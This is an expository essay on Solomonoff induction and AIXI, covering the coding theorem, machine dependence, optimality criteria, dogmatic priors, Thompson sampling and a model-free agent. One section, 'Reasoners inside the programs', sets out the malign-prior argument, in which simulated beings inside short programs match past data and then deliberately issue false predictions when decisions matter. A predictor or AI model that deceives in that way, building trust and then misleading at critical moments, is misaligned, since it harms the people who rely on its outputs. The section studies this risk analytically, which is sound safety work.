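One might expect the shortest program to be a good substitute for the vote among all programs, because each extra bit halves a program's weight. But there are also more long programs than short ones, and their combined weight could outweigh that of the shortest. For finite objects it can't do so by more than a constant factor. Write Q(x) for the total weight of all programs that print x and then stop. The coding theorem, which Levin proved, states that

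−log₂ Q(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log₂ Q(x) + c

where c depends on the machine but not on x. The shortest program for x therefore has at least a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of the total weight, however large x is. If c were 3, this would be one eighth.

The proof shows that an object with many long programs must also have a short one. We run all programs in parallel and track, for each object x, the total weight of the programs that have printed x and stopped. Each time this total reaches a new power of two, 2⁻ᵏ, we reserve a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The codewords for x have a combined weight of at most Q(x), and the Q(x) of all objects sum to at most 1, so by Kraft's inequality all the codewords fit. The shortest codeword for x is at most about two bits longer than −log₂ Q(x). A fixed program can decode it by repeating the same procedure, and the length of that program accounts for the rest of the constant.

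Prediction concerns growing sequences, so the relevant total is M(x), the weight of all minimal programs whose output begins with x. Levin conjectured that the shortest of these programs again contributes a constant share of the total, but Péter Gács refuted this in 1983. Roughly, the difficulty is that the codewords for a sequence's continuations must now begin with the codeword for the sequence itself. The weight of a continuation may become known only after the procedure has given the neighbouring codewords to something else.

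The shortfall is small. According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Km(x) exceeds −log₂ M(x) by at most the length of a program for the number −log₂ M(x), plus a constant. If that number is 1,000, the excess is at most about 20 bits plus the constant. Poland and Hutter call Gács's proof very subtle and say the phenomenon is still not completely understood.

Even a share that never fell below a fixed minimum wouldn't guarantee good predictions. The vote's probability for the next symbol a is the ratio M(xa)/M(x), and the best-program rule estimates both quantities. If the shortest program has half the weight for x but only a quarter of the weight for xa, the predicted probability is half what it should be. Errors of this size could recur forever without either share falling below a quarter. Hutter therefore warns against assuming that two complexity measures with close values predict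 equally well.

If the sequence has a program and involves no chance, the shortest-program rule does converge. Hutter finds that its score for the symbol that comes next approaches 1 quickly, but its scores for the other symbols can take a long time to fall. In the example with eight hypotheses, the best score for the record followed by a zero is always 1/8, the same as for the record alone. The correct symbol, zero, therefore has the maximum score of 1 from the start, but the wrong symbol also scores 1 for the first seven steps.

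When the source involves chance, the shortest-program rule can fail with positive probability. The shortest program then has to include the random outcomes, and which continuation has the shorter program may depend on the arbitrary choice of machine. Two-part MDL avoids this by counting the code length of the random outcomes separately from the length of the hypothesis, which is why Poland and Hutter can prove that it converges. Hutter thinks modest extra assumptions might be enough to guarantee that the shortest-program rule performs well, and he doesn't claim that it fails on the sequences people meet in practice.

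The rule does even worse if it uses K, the length of the shortest program that prints the record and then stops. Such a program must specify where to stop, so "a million ones, then a zero" may be shorter to describe than "a million and one ones". Hutter reports that K fails completely as a basis for prediction.

### Reasons for choosing one hypothesis

People often want an explanation as well as a prediction. A physicist can publish an equation, and her colleagues can derive its consequences, test it and build on it. A weighted average of all programs that fit the data is much harder to understand or communicate, even if it predicts slightly better.

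A single hypothesis also takes less computation to use. Once the learner has found it, she can run it alone, whereas a weighted vote requires her to run all the others too. Poland and Hutter point out that many common machine learning methods are approximately static MDL. For example, an engineer who trains a neural network with a penalty on complexity searches for one model that balances simplicity against fit, then predicts with that model alone. The learner saves the most computation if she never has to search again, because switching to a new hypothesis whenever the old one fails requires her to keep the alternatives or be able to find them again.

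A selected hypothesis can predict well without being true. Poland and Hutter give an example in which the true hypothesis, an endless row of zeros, has a starting weight of 1/8. The only rival hypothesis gives a 1 probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. After a long row of zeros, the rival has lost about 71% of its weight but still has twice as much as the true hypothesis. MDL therefore selects the rival forever, although the rival's predictions soon become almost perfect. In other examples, MDL keeps switching between two hypotheses whose predictions grow more and more alike. Poland and Hutter prove that the selection does settle if, under every hypothesis, the observations are independent and each symbol's probability is either zero or above some fixed minimum.

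### Reasons for keeping the vote

The vote's advantage is greatest when the leading hypothesis is wrong and overconfident. Suppose a coin is either fair or always lands tails, with equal starting weights, and the first toss is tails. The always-tails hypothesis now has two thirds of the weight, so static MDL selects it and gives heads a probability of zero. If the coin is fair, heads will eventually come up, and static MDL's log loss will be infinite. The vote gives heads a probability of 1/6 on the second toss, so it loses about 2.6 bits if heads comes up then.

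The choice between one program and a weighted vote matters for decisions because an unlikely hypothesis can determine the best action, as when a patient has a 10% chance of cancer. A learner who needs a single explanation can still publish the leading hypothesis and use the vote to decide what to do. But she still has to compute the vote or find an approximation that takes less computation.

Neither rule has these guarantees if the source is missing from the list. Poland and Hutter cite work by Peter Grünwald and John Langford in which MDL then fails dramatically, and they suggest that a practitioner who doubts that the list contains the source may do better with a method that doesn't assume it does.

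### A test with hypotheses from a language model

Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, tested weighted voting on a list of candidate rules that was almost certainly incomplete. They used three tasks based on the Mini-ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 proposed six rules in English for each of the first two tasks and twenty for the third.

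The researchers combined the proposals in two ways. In the Solomonoff-style method, they scored each proposal by multiplying its simplicity by the fraction of cells it got right in the training examples. Simplicity decreased linearly with the length of the proposal's text. For comparison, they used Bayesian model averaging, starting with equal weights and updating them by Bayes' rule, with some chance of error allowed in every cell. Both methods chose the colour with the most weight for each of the 25 cells in the test grid.

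| Task | Proposals | Solomonoff-style score | Bayesian model averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns shift alternately up and down | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Shape moves to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Columns shift alternately up and down | 20 | 60% | 64% |

The differences are four cells in the first task and one cell, in the opposite direction, in the third. With three tasks and no significance test, these differences can't show that either method is more accurate.

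Barber and colleagues put more emphasis on confidence. In the first task, Bayesian averaging often gave its chosen colour a probability near 0.9, while the Solomonoff-style score gave about 0.65 to 0.68 to cells in one corner of the grid. They conclude that their method is better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely match how often it is right, but they report no measure of calibration. In the second task, every cell was correct, so the more confident method was better calibrated.

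The lower confidence also has little to do with Solomonoff's theory. His prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit, a far steeper penalty than a linear one. He updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the penalties for wrong cells. Under the researchers' formula, a proposal that gets 80% of the cells right keeps 80% of its score. In the second task, a proposal that the shape rotates kept 18% of the weight under that formula but 3% under Bayesian averaging.

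Both methods are weighted votes, so the experiment doesn't test whether a vote beats the single best hypothesis. Testing that would require a third column with the accuracy of the top-ranked proposal alone.

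## How much depends on the programming language

A task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, so two people who use different languages start with different weights for the same hypotheses and can make different predictions from the same data.

### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines, and write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the lengths of the shortest programs that print x on each. The invariance theorem states that

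|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

where the constant c depends on the two machines but not on x.

The proof uses a translator. Because U is universal, it can run any program written for V if it first reads a description of V. Call this description t. When U reads t followed by a program p, it prints whatever V would print for p. Now take the shortest program for x on V and put t in front of it. The result is a program for x on U, though perhaps not the shortest one, so

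K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of t

A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with the machines swapped, and c is the length of the longer translator. The argument also works for hypotheses if we replace programs that print x with programs that compute a distribution μ.

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found the theorem independently in the 1960s. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, quotes Kolmogorov calling the resulting complexity "almost invariant".

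If both translators are 100 bits long, a hypothesis can have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as much weight on one machine as on the other. The ratio between two hypotheses can shift by up to 2²⁰⁰, because switching machines may make one hypothesis 100 bits longer and the other 100 bits shorter. If one hypothesis gives every observation twice the probability that the other does, 200 observations offset this shift. An astronomer with millions of measurements has far more than that, but someone with a dozen observations may reach opposite conclusions on the two machines.

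The translators can also be much longer than 100 bits. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, however complex, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. We can build one by changing how U handles the first bit of input. If the bit is 1, the new machine prints the chosen string and stops, and if it is 0, the machine runs the rest of the input as U would. Every program for U still works on the new machine with one extra bit, a 0, at the front. But a translator that lets U simulate the new machine has to contain the whole string.

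### Choosing the machine before or after the data

Sterkenburg distinguishes two ways to read "the same up to a constant". If we choose two machines and then observe a longer and longer record, the difference in complexity per symbol is at most c/n after n symbols, where c is the constant. A constant of 100 bits amounts to 0.1 bits per symbol after a thousand symbols and 0.0001 after a million. In this sense, the choice of machine stops mattering. But if we start with a particular finite record and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like.

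For example, suppose the record is 0101 and we want the vote to predict a 1 next. We build a machine W that runs U on the rest of its input if the first ten bits are all 0, and otherwise prints 0101 followed by 1s forever. With random input, W prints this sequence with probability at least 1023/1024. After 0101, the vote on W therefore assigns a probability of more than 0.999 to a 1, whatever probability the vote on U assigns. If W printed 0s after 0101 instead, the vote would favour a 0 just as strongly.

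If the next bit is a 0, it rules out the built-in sequence. The remaining programs are U's, each with 1/1024 of its former weight, so W and U make identical predictions from then on. W's total log loss never exceeds U's by more than 10 bits. Both readings are therefore correct about W. It predicts almost as well as U over a long record, but its prediction of the fifth bit is completely unreliable.

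Defenders of the theory usually answer the charge of arbitrariness by pointing to this kind of convergence. Neth (2022) accepts it as a mathematical fact in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. When a computable source generates the data, the vote on each universal machine converges to the source's probabilities with probability 1, so the votes on any two machines also converge to each other. In his 2016 paper, Sterkenburg inferred convergence from the constant factor between the two machines' probabilities, but in 2026 he noted that this factor doesn't guarantee convergence on every sequence.

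When a record is short, Rathmanner and Hutter suggest adding everything the reasoner already knows to the start of it. The combined record is long, so a bias like W's has probably already failed somewhere in it. This works if the reasoner chose the machine before collecting the knowledge. But the combined record is still finite, so someone who knows it can design a machine that fits all of it and then predicts whatever they like.

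### The search for a natural machine

Nobody would use W in practice, and Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as a "philosophical nuisance". They compare designing one to building a long, arbitrary number into a computer's hardware. A natural machine, in their sense, has no such bias. As a test, they propose the short compiler assumption, that for any two natural systems, a short program on one can run all the programs of the other. A machine with a complex string built in fails the test, because a program that runs its programs on a natural machine must contain the string and so can't be short.

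Someone has to choose the machine on which to measure the translators. If that machine already has a complex string built in, other machines with the same bias will pass. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that choosing the most natural machine as the standard would be circular. They expect the exact choice to have little practical effect as long as the machine is intuitively natural. They also think it may be easier to agree on a natural way of encoding programs than on a natural machine.

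Sterkenburg sees no principled way to single out one machine. He cites a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to define a version of the theory that doesn't depend on the machine. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines should be hard for other machines to imitate, but he concluded that the dependence can't be removed completely.

Solomonoff long considered the dependence on the programming language a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but in his later work he accepted the choice of machine as a way for reasoners to express what they already know. Carnap had made a similar change. In 1950 he proposed a single measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and in 1952 he replaced it with an infinite family of measures, from which the user selects one by setting a parameter.

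Another way to avoid choosing a universal machine might be to give every such machine a positive weight and average the probabilities they assign to a sequence, as Young (2026) does in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. Young proves that the predictors defined this way are exactly the Solomonoff predictors, so any such average is equivalent to the Solomonoff predictor for some single machine. The user has to choose the weights instead of a machine, which leaves just as much freedom.

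### The argument for Occam's razor

The choice of machine also affects the claim that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor. Sterkenburg finds the following argument in the standard textbook by Li and Vitányi and in many other writings on the theory:

1. Solomonoff predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity, because they give more probability to sequences with shorter programs.
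2. Solomonoff predictors are reliable in essentially every case, because their predictions converge to the true probabilities.
3. Therefore, predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

If the argument succeeded, it would show that preferring simple theories leads to the truth. That would be a remarkable result, because people often defend the preference only as convenient or elegant.

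Sterkenburg's objection starts from the equivalence, described earlier, between universal machines with random input and Bayesian mixtures. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved an exact version in 2013, in which the mixtures cover all effective hypotheses and have effective weights. "Effective" means that a program can approach the probabilities from below, though we may never know how close it is.

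We can therefore describe the same predictors without mentioning program length. We list all the effective hypotheses in any order that a program can generate, even if it puts some long programs before shorter ones, and give the nth hypothesis the weight 1/(n(n + 1)). These weights sum to 1. By domination, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of the nth hypothesis by at most log₂(n(n + 1)) bits, which is about 40 bits for the millionth.

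Sterkenburg then restates the premises. A predictor in this class assumes an effective source, because it gives positive weight to all effective hypotheses and no others. "In essentially every case" means "whenever the source is effective". So the argument shows only that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. By domination, a Bayesian mixture over any countable list of hypotheses is likewise reliable if the source is on the list.

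Young's paper supports this point. It separates three properties that a machine might need to count as universal. The weakest is that it can print every finite sequence. A machine that copies its input has this property but predicts badly, since it gives a row of n zeros a probability of only 2⁻ⁿ. The next is that its probabilities dominate those of every other machine. The strongest is that it can imitate every other machine, and Solomonoff induction uses machines of this kind.

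A predictor can dominate all effective hypotheses, and so have the same kind of guarantee as Solomonoff's, without belonging to his class. Wood and colleagues found one that gives the first bit a probability of exactly 1/2 of being 0 and 1/2 of being 1. No machine that imitates every other can produce these probabilities, because it must sometimes imitate a machine that never prints anything, which makes its probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to less than 1.

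The equivalence can also be read as support for Solomonoff's approach. *Predictability and Randomness* (2024) proves a similar result for a broad class of predictors and concludes that we can in principle consider only methods that favour sequences with short or numerous encodings. On this reading, all of these predictors already favoured short descriptions.

Sterkenburg answers that such a preference for simplicity is too easy to find. Any predictor defines a code in which a sequence of probability p has a description of about −log₂ p bits, so every predictor gives higher probability to sequences with shorter descriptions in its own code. In the code defined by the vote on W, for example, 0101111 is extremely simple. Occam's razor can guide prediction only with an independent standard for which descriptions count as short, and the theory has none because it treats all universal machines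 alike.

Rathmanner and Hutter, who call the universal prior "completely objective", also defend it by claiming that any other reasonable prior gives about the same error bounds or weaker ones. Suppose a 200-bit program can compute someone's preferred prior. A short program can use that prior to build a code for the hypotheses, so K(μ) is at most about 200 bits more than −log₂ of the weight that the preferred prior gives μ. The universal prior's log-loss bound is therefore at most about 200 bits worse for every hypothesis, plus a constant that depends on the machine.

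This is an advantage for someone who has no idea which prior to use and expects a long record. It doesn't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. A scientist who prefers short programs in an ordinary programming language may well predict better than one who uses W, but that would be because the language suits the world she is studying. Sterkenburg therefore thinks that arguments for a natural machine look like arguments for a particular assumption about the data, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

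### Reasoners inside the programs

Even on an intuitively natural machine, some short programs may match past data and then make false predictions. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces a long debate about such programs to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who argued that a short program can specify a whole universe with simple laws. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If such a universe runs long enough, intelligent beings with their own goals may emerge in it. The program also needs a rule for its output, such as "print the state of this cell at every hundredth step". If the beings guess that someone is using the universal prior to make important decisions, they could try to control that cell, match the observed data for a long time,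 and then print something false when a prediction matters to them.

Their program would have to compete with one that describes our physics and then specifies the camera or other instrument that records the data. Finding one instrument in a vast universe may take many bits, and Christiano suspects that the beings' program could be shorter. But the beings can't tell from inside their universe which cell the program prints, so they would have to guess which outputs are simplest to specify, try to control those, and work out which data to imitate. The argument depends on which program is shorter, which depends partly on the machine.

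The log-loss bound limits the total damage such programs can do. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the vote loses at most about 1,000 bits more than that program on any record. Giving only a 1/1000 chance to a bit that the honest program predicts with certainty adds about 10 bits of loss, so the vote can do this at most about 100 times, even in an endless record. After each false bit, any further deception has to come from another program that has matched the data so far.

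The bound allows those hundred errors to occur anywhere in the record. In a record of a billion bits, they would hardly change the average loss, and a test on randomly chosen bits would probably miss them all. But log loss doesn't depend on what a prediction is used for, so a mistake about one pixel in a camera image adds the same 10 bits as a mistake about whether a reactor is safe to restart.

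## From prediction to rational action

Solomonoff induction predicts observations that the reasoner does not influence. An agent also acts, and its actions may affect what it observes next. Hutter's AIXI extends the weighted vote to this case. Its hypotheses are still programs, but each program takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards.

### How AIXI chooses an action

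At each step, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A program for the environment can use the actions up to the present step, but not later ones.

A program is consistent with the history if it returns the percepts that the agent received when given the actions that the agent took. As in prediction, programs that fail this test drop out. Write ξ(e | h, a) for the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that return e if the agent now takes action a. If the agent cares about rewards up to some last step m (its horizon), the value of an action is

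Q(h, a) = the sum of ξ(e | h, a) × (r + V(hae)) over all percepts e

V(h) = the largest Q(h, a) over all actions a

Here hae is the history h extended by a and e, and V is zero after step m. AIXI takes the action with the largest Q(h, a). Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI more briefly as the best policy for the universal mixture ξ. Instead of ending at step m, they use discounting, which gives later rewards less and less weight, and they rescale the values to between 0 and 1.

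Suppose a machine has two levers, A and B, and only two programs could describe it. In the 3-bit program, A always gives a reward of 0.6 and B gives none. In the 5-bit program, A also gives 0.6, but B always gives 1. The programs' starting weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so they have 0.8 and 0.2 of the total weight.

With one pull left, A has an expected reward of 0.6 and B has 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent pulls A. With ten pulls left, its expected total is 6 if it pulls A every time. If it pulls B first, the result eliminates one of the programs. With probability 0.2, B gives a reward of 1, and the agent keeps pulling it for a total of 10. With probability 0.8, B gives nothing, and the agent switches to A for an expected 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5.4 = 6.32. Pulling A first and B second gives 6.24, so AIXI pulls B first.

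The agent tries B because the formula includes the value of what the agent could do with the information, so it needs no separate rule for experimenting. The two plans break even at six pulls, where each is worth 3.6.

An agent that followed the single best program would do worse here. The 3-bit program gives B no reward, so the agent would pull A every time. Both programs give the same rewards for A, so the agent would never find evidence against the one it follows. A predictor using the best-program rule eliminates a program with each error, but an agent can choose actions that never test its hypothesis.

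### Deriving the agent from principles of choice

Hutter's definition stipulates the weights and the rule of maximising expected reward. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, try to derive both from requirements on an agent's behaviour. They start with prediction, where a hidden program produces a sequence of bits and the agent must submit a program as its guess. A table gives the reward R(i, j) for submitting program i when program j is the true one.

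Sunehag and Hutter's first principle, computability, is that the guess must be a program, so the alternatives the agent has to consider are programs. They treat this principle as part of the task they set the agent.

The second principle is rationality, in the sense of consistent betting. Each guess i amounts to a bet that pays R(i, j) if program j is true, and the agent can decline it and receive nothing. Sunehag and Hutter impose three axioms:

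- The agent is willing to accept a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the reverse bet, which swaps gains and losses.
- If it is willing to accept two bets, it is willing to accept their sum, and any positive multiple of either.
- It is willing to accept any bet that cannot lose, and it insists on accepting one that is sure to win.

From these axioms they prove that there are nonnegative weights p_j, with a finite sum, such that the agent accepts a bet if its weighted payoff is positive and rejects it if that payoff is negative. In the proof, each bet is a point in a space with one coordinate for every program. The acceptable bets and the rejectable ones form two convex regions that mirror each other, and a flat surface through zero separates them. The direction of this surface gives the weights.

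The agent prefers guess i to guess k if it would accept the difference between the two bets, so it submits the program i with the largest sum of p_j × R(i, j) over all j. This choice depends on the payoff under every program that has positive weight. If only the next bit matters, and a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one −1, the agent predicts by weighted majority. The program it submits then only encodes that prediction, and may not be the hypothesis it finds most likely.

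The rationality axioms alone allow an agent to put all its weight on one program. The third principle, indifference, rules this out by requiring the first choice to depend only on the rewards and the lengths of the programs. The agent treats each new bit of a code as equally likely to be 0 or 1.

As with the draws from the urn, the probabilities depend on how the alternatives are described. If the code is a universal machine, indifference yields the universal prior for that machine, so the derivation still does not determine which machine to use.

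The last principle is time consistency. If the agent's best guess for the next few bits begins with a 1, and the next bit is a 1, the agent must keep the rest of the guess. Because this has to hold for every table of rewards, the relative weights of the surviving sequences can't change, so the agent has to update by Bayes' rule.

To get from prediction to AIXI, Sunehag and Hutter replace sequences with environments and guesses with policies. R(i, j) becomes the total reward that policy i earns in environment j, and the agent picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of rewards across environments. Their proof assumes that the rewards shrink towards zero along the list of environments, which they admit is somewhat restrictive. Without this assumption, the value of a bet may no longer be a sum over individual environments, and they need an extra assumption to restore the result.

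The axioms about bets are close to the standard ones for expected utility. They suit money less well than rewards that already measure utility, since a person can reasonably accept a bet for ten dollars and refuse the same bet for ten thousand. These axioms are compatible with any prior. The assumptions of computability and indifference distinguish AIXI from other Bayesian agents, but a critic who sees no reason to favour the reference machine can reject indifference without being inconsistent.

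### Senses of optimality

AIXI has the highest expected reward according to its own prior, but this does not guarantee that it does well in the environment it is actually in. The table lists the main criteria for doing well. In it, "gap" means the best expected future reward available from the current history minus the expected future reward of the agent's policy.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does AIXI meet it? |
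|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimality | Highest expected reward under the universal mixture | Yes, by definition |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Yes |
| Self-optimisation | The gap goes to zero in every environment of a class, if any policy can achieve this | Yes, but the condition fails for the class of all computable environments |
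| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment | No |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average gap over time goes to zero with probability 1 | No |

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the first criterion into a measure of intelligence in 2007. They took intelligence to mean an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored a policy π by

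Υ(π) = the sum of w(ν) × V(π, ν) over all environments ν

where w(ν) is the universal prior's weight for ν and V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI maximises this same sum, so it gets the top score. No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the environments include one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, whatever the agent does. AIXI itself is incomputable, but a computable policy can come as close to its score as we like by storing AIXI's actions for all histories up to some length. Discounting makes the rewards after that negligible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe Universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

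AIXI also learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, for the same reason that Solomonoff's predictions converge. It may never learn what other actions would have brought. Suppose the agent with the two levers always looks five pulls ahead. Its expected total reward is 2.92 if it tries B first and 3 if it pulls A throughout, so it pulls A. Since A gives 0.6 under both programs, their shares stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent makes the same choice at every later step. If B would in fact give 1, the agent gets 0.4 less than it could on every pull forever, even though it correctly predicts every reward it receives.

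Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in some computable environments. According to Leike and Hutter, this is because an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it has explored enough to correct its prior. However, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in classes of environments where the agent can always get back to any state, provided its horizon grows without limit.

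### Priors that prevent exploration

Leike and Hutter show how bad the effect of the prior can be. For any computable policy, such as "always pull A" or "do nothing", they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever, an outcome they call hell. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment has a positive weight.

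With ε = 0.1, the threatening environment has about 91% of the total weight and the original mixture about 9%. A deviation can yield reward only if the threat is false, so its expected value is at most about 0.09. Following the policy has the same value as it did under the original mixture, and AIXI follows it as long as that value is more than 0.1. While it does, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no observation changes their shares of the weight.

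For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI sticks to it, though it could earn 1/2 on average by tossing a coin. The expected loss of future reward for deviating has no effect on an agent that cares only about the next reward, and such an agent learns to predict the sequence.

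Over a long record, a bad prior does little harm to Solomonoff induction. The predictor sees the next bit regardless of what it expected, so a bad prior adds only a limited number of bits to its total loss. But an agent can avoid the evidence that would correct its prior, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

These priors are also hard to exclude by requiring a natural machine. Rathmanner and Hutter test for long translators between machines. In the example with ε = 0.1, a 4-bit translator is enough to run the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy and ε, which can both be simple. So a machine whose prior predicts hell for any action other than doing nothing could pass the test.

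Leike and Hutter's other construction, the indifference prior, makes all policies equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. If there are two actions, every program begins with m random bits, and the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one whenever the bit for that step is 1. The environment therefore receives a random action at each step, whatever the agent does. This prior is easier to dismiss, because all its programs are longer than m bits and it stops working if the agent's lifetime increases. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike adds a prior that keeps AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from acting at all.

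These results undermine the Legg–Hutter measure as an objective scale. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on a scale based on another machine, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum on a scale based on a suitably chosen machine.

Pareto optimality is no better as a criterion, because every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose a rival policy does better than π in some environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's next action matches π's and reward 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable, and π gets more reward than the rival there. So no policy can do at least as well as π in every environment and better in some.

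Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property that is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of universal machine, and they call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. Their theorems show that bad universal priors exist, but not that an ordinary programming language would produce one. However, the agent that looks five pulls ahead never tries the better lever, even though its prior contains no threat of hell.

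### Thompson sampling

One repair, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also describes, is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does this by having the agent pick one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, a period long enough to contain most of the discounted reward. Then it updates the weights and picks again.

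In the two-lever example, the agent draws the 5-bit program with probability 0.2, and when it does, it pulls B. It takes five draws on average to reach that program, and a single pull of B then shows which program is right. Like the best-program rule, Thompson sampling acts on one hypothesis at a time, but it samples every hypothesis in proportion to its weight.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible goes to zero in every environment on a countable list. This holds for any prior that gives each environment a positive weight, so a dogmatic prior can delay learning but not prevent it. The weights eventually concentrate on environments that the agent can't tell apart from the true one. Because the agent might follow the best policy for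 any of these environments, they must also agree about what those policies would bring. The best policy for the environment the agent draws is therefore increasingly likely to be almost the best in the true one.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it allows serious mistakes to recur forever as long as they become rarer. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing at first, but may unlock a reward of 1 after some step k. The agent has to keep checking because k could always be later than the steps it has tried. Each check commits it to two actions in a row without reward, and with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap after the first of these is at least 0.045. The gap therefore does not converge to zero with probability 1. Leike and colleagues left open whether any policy that uses chance could meet this stronger requirement,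 and Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter presented one in 2019.

A second theorem concerns regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. For Thompson sampling, the average regret per step goes to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and its horizon grows more slowly than the time elapsed. Recovery is essential because once an agent is in a trap where every action gives zero reward, all its actions are equally good. The gap between its policy and the best one from that point is then zero, even if a policy that avoided the trap would have earned far more. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because one of them might contain a large reward.

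Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose that one of 101 levers always gives a reward of 0.999, one of the other hundred gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with a moderate discount rate pulls the first lever forever and forgoes a total reward of 0.1 over a hundred pulls. Thompson sampling searches for the best lever and forgoes about 50. AIXI's way of exploring is best if its prior is sound, but Thompson sampling offers some protection against a poor one.

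### A universal agent without a model of its environment

AIXI and the Thompson sampler both choose actions using hypotheses about the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that has no such hypotheses. For each action it could take now, AIQI predicts its return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps. The prediction is a weighted combination of return-predictors, rules that assign probabilities to the possible returns given the history and the action. AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, except on a small fraction of steps, when it acts at random.

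The agent learns an action's return only H steps after taking it. Kim and Lee therefore rotate among several mixtures, so that the results of each mixture's earlier predictions are available before it predicts again.

AIQI never plans ahead. It estimates the return from taking each action and then continuing to behave as it currently does, and picks the action with the highest estimate. This improves its behaviour, which changes the returns it has to predict, and the cycle repeats. Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, the gap between AIQI's expected return and the best achievable eventually stays below any chosen tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent meets the theorem's conditions if it acts at random on one step in a thousand, predicts returns over 66 steps, rounds them to a thousand levels and rotates among 104 mixtures. In the long run, AIQI's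 expected reward under the universal mixture also comes within the same tolerance of AIXI's.

The proof assumes that the list of return-predictors includes the correct one. This is demanding because the correct predictor depends on AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on the list. The guarantee also has the same weakness as the one for Thompson sampling. If some action that is always available leads to a reward of 0 forever, AIQI will eventually take it in one of its random steps.

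AIXI keeps one advantage over AIQI when the data come from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee construct a game in which pressing button 1 at every step of a round pays 1, while starting with any other button guarantees a small reward. Suppose a round has two steps, the small reward is 0.3, and the player AIQI watches presses 1 again only 15% of the time after starting with it. AIQI learns that starting with 1 earns 0.15 on average, so when it takes over, it starts with another button and earns about 0.3. An agent that had learned the rules of the game from the same record would press 1 twice.

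## Why the ideal needs infinite computation

Solomonoff induction and AIXI both depend on a weighted vote of all programs, which no computer, however fast, can carry out exactly. There are infinitely many programs to run. Some never print their next bit, and no general method can identify all the programs that never do. Wherever we stop the search, we can't tell how close the result is to the true one.

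The number of programs would not be a serious obstacle on its own. Suppose we could list the hypotheses, give the nth one the weight 1/(n(n + 1)), and calculate the probability that each gives to the record. The first thousand would then have all but 1/1001 of the weight. If they contribute at least 0.1 to the record's probability, the rest can change the next prediction by at most about 0.01. Including more hypotheses would make the prediction as accurate as we like, so it would be computable.

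The trouble with a list of all programs is that we can neither count nor dismiss one that is still running.

### A program that hasn't finished

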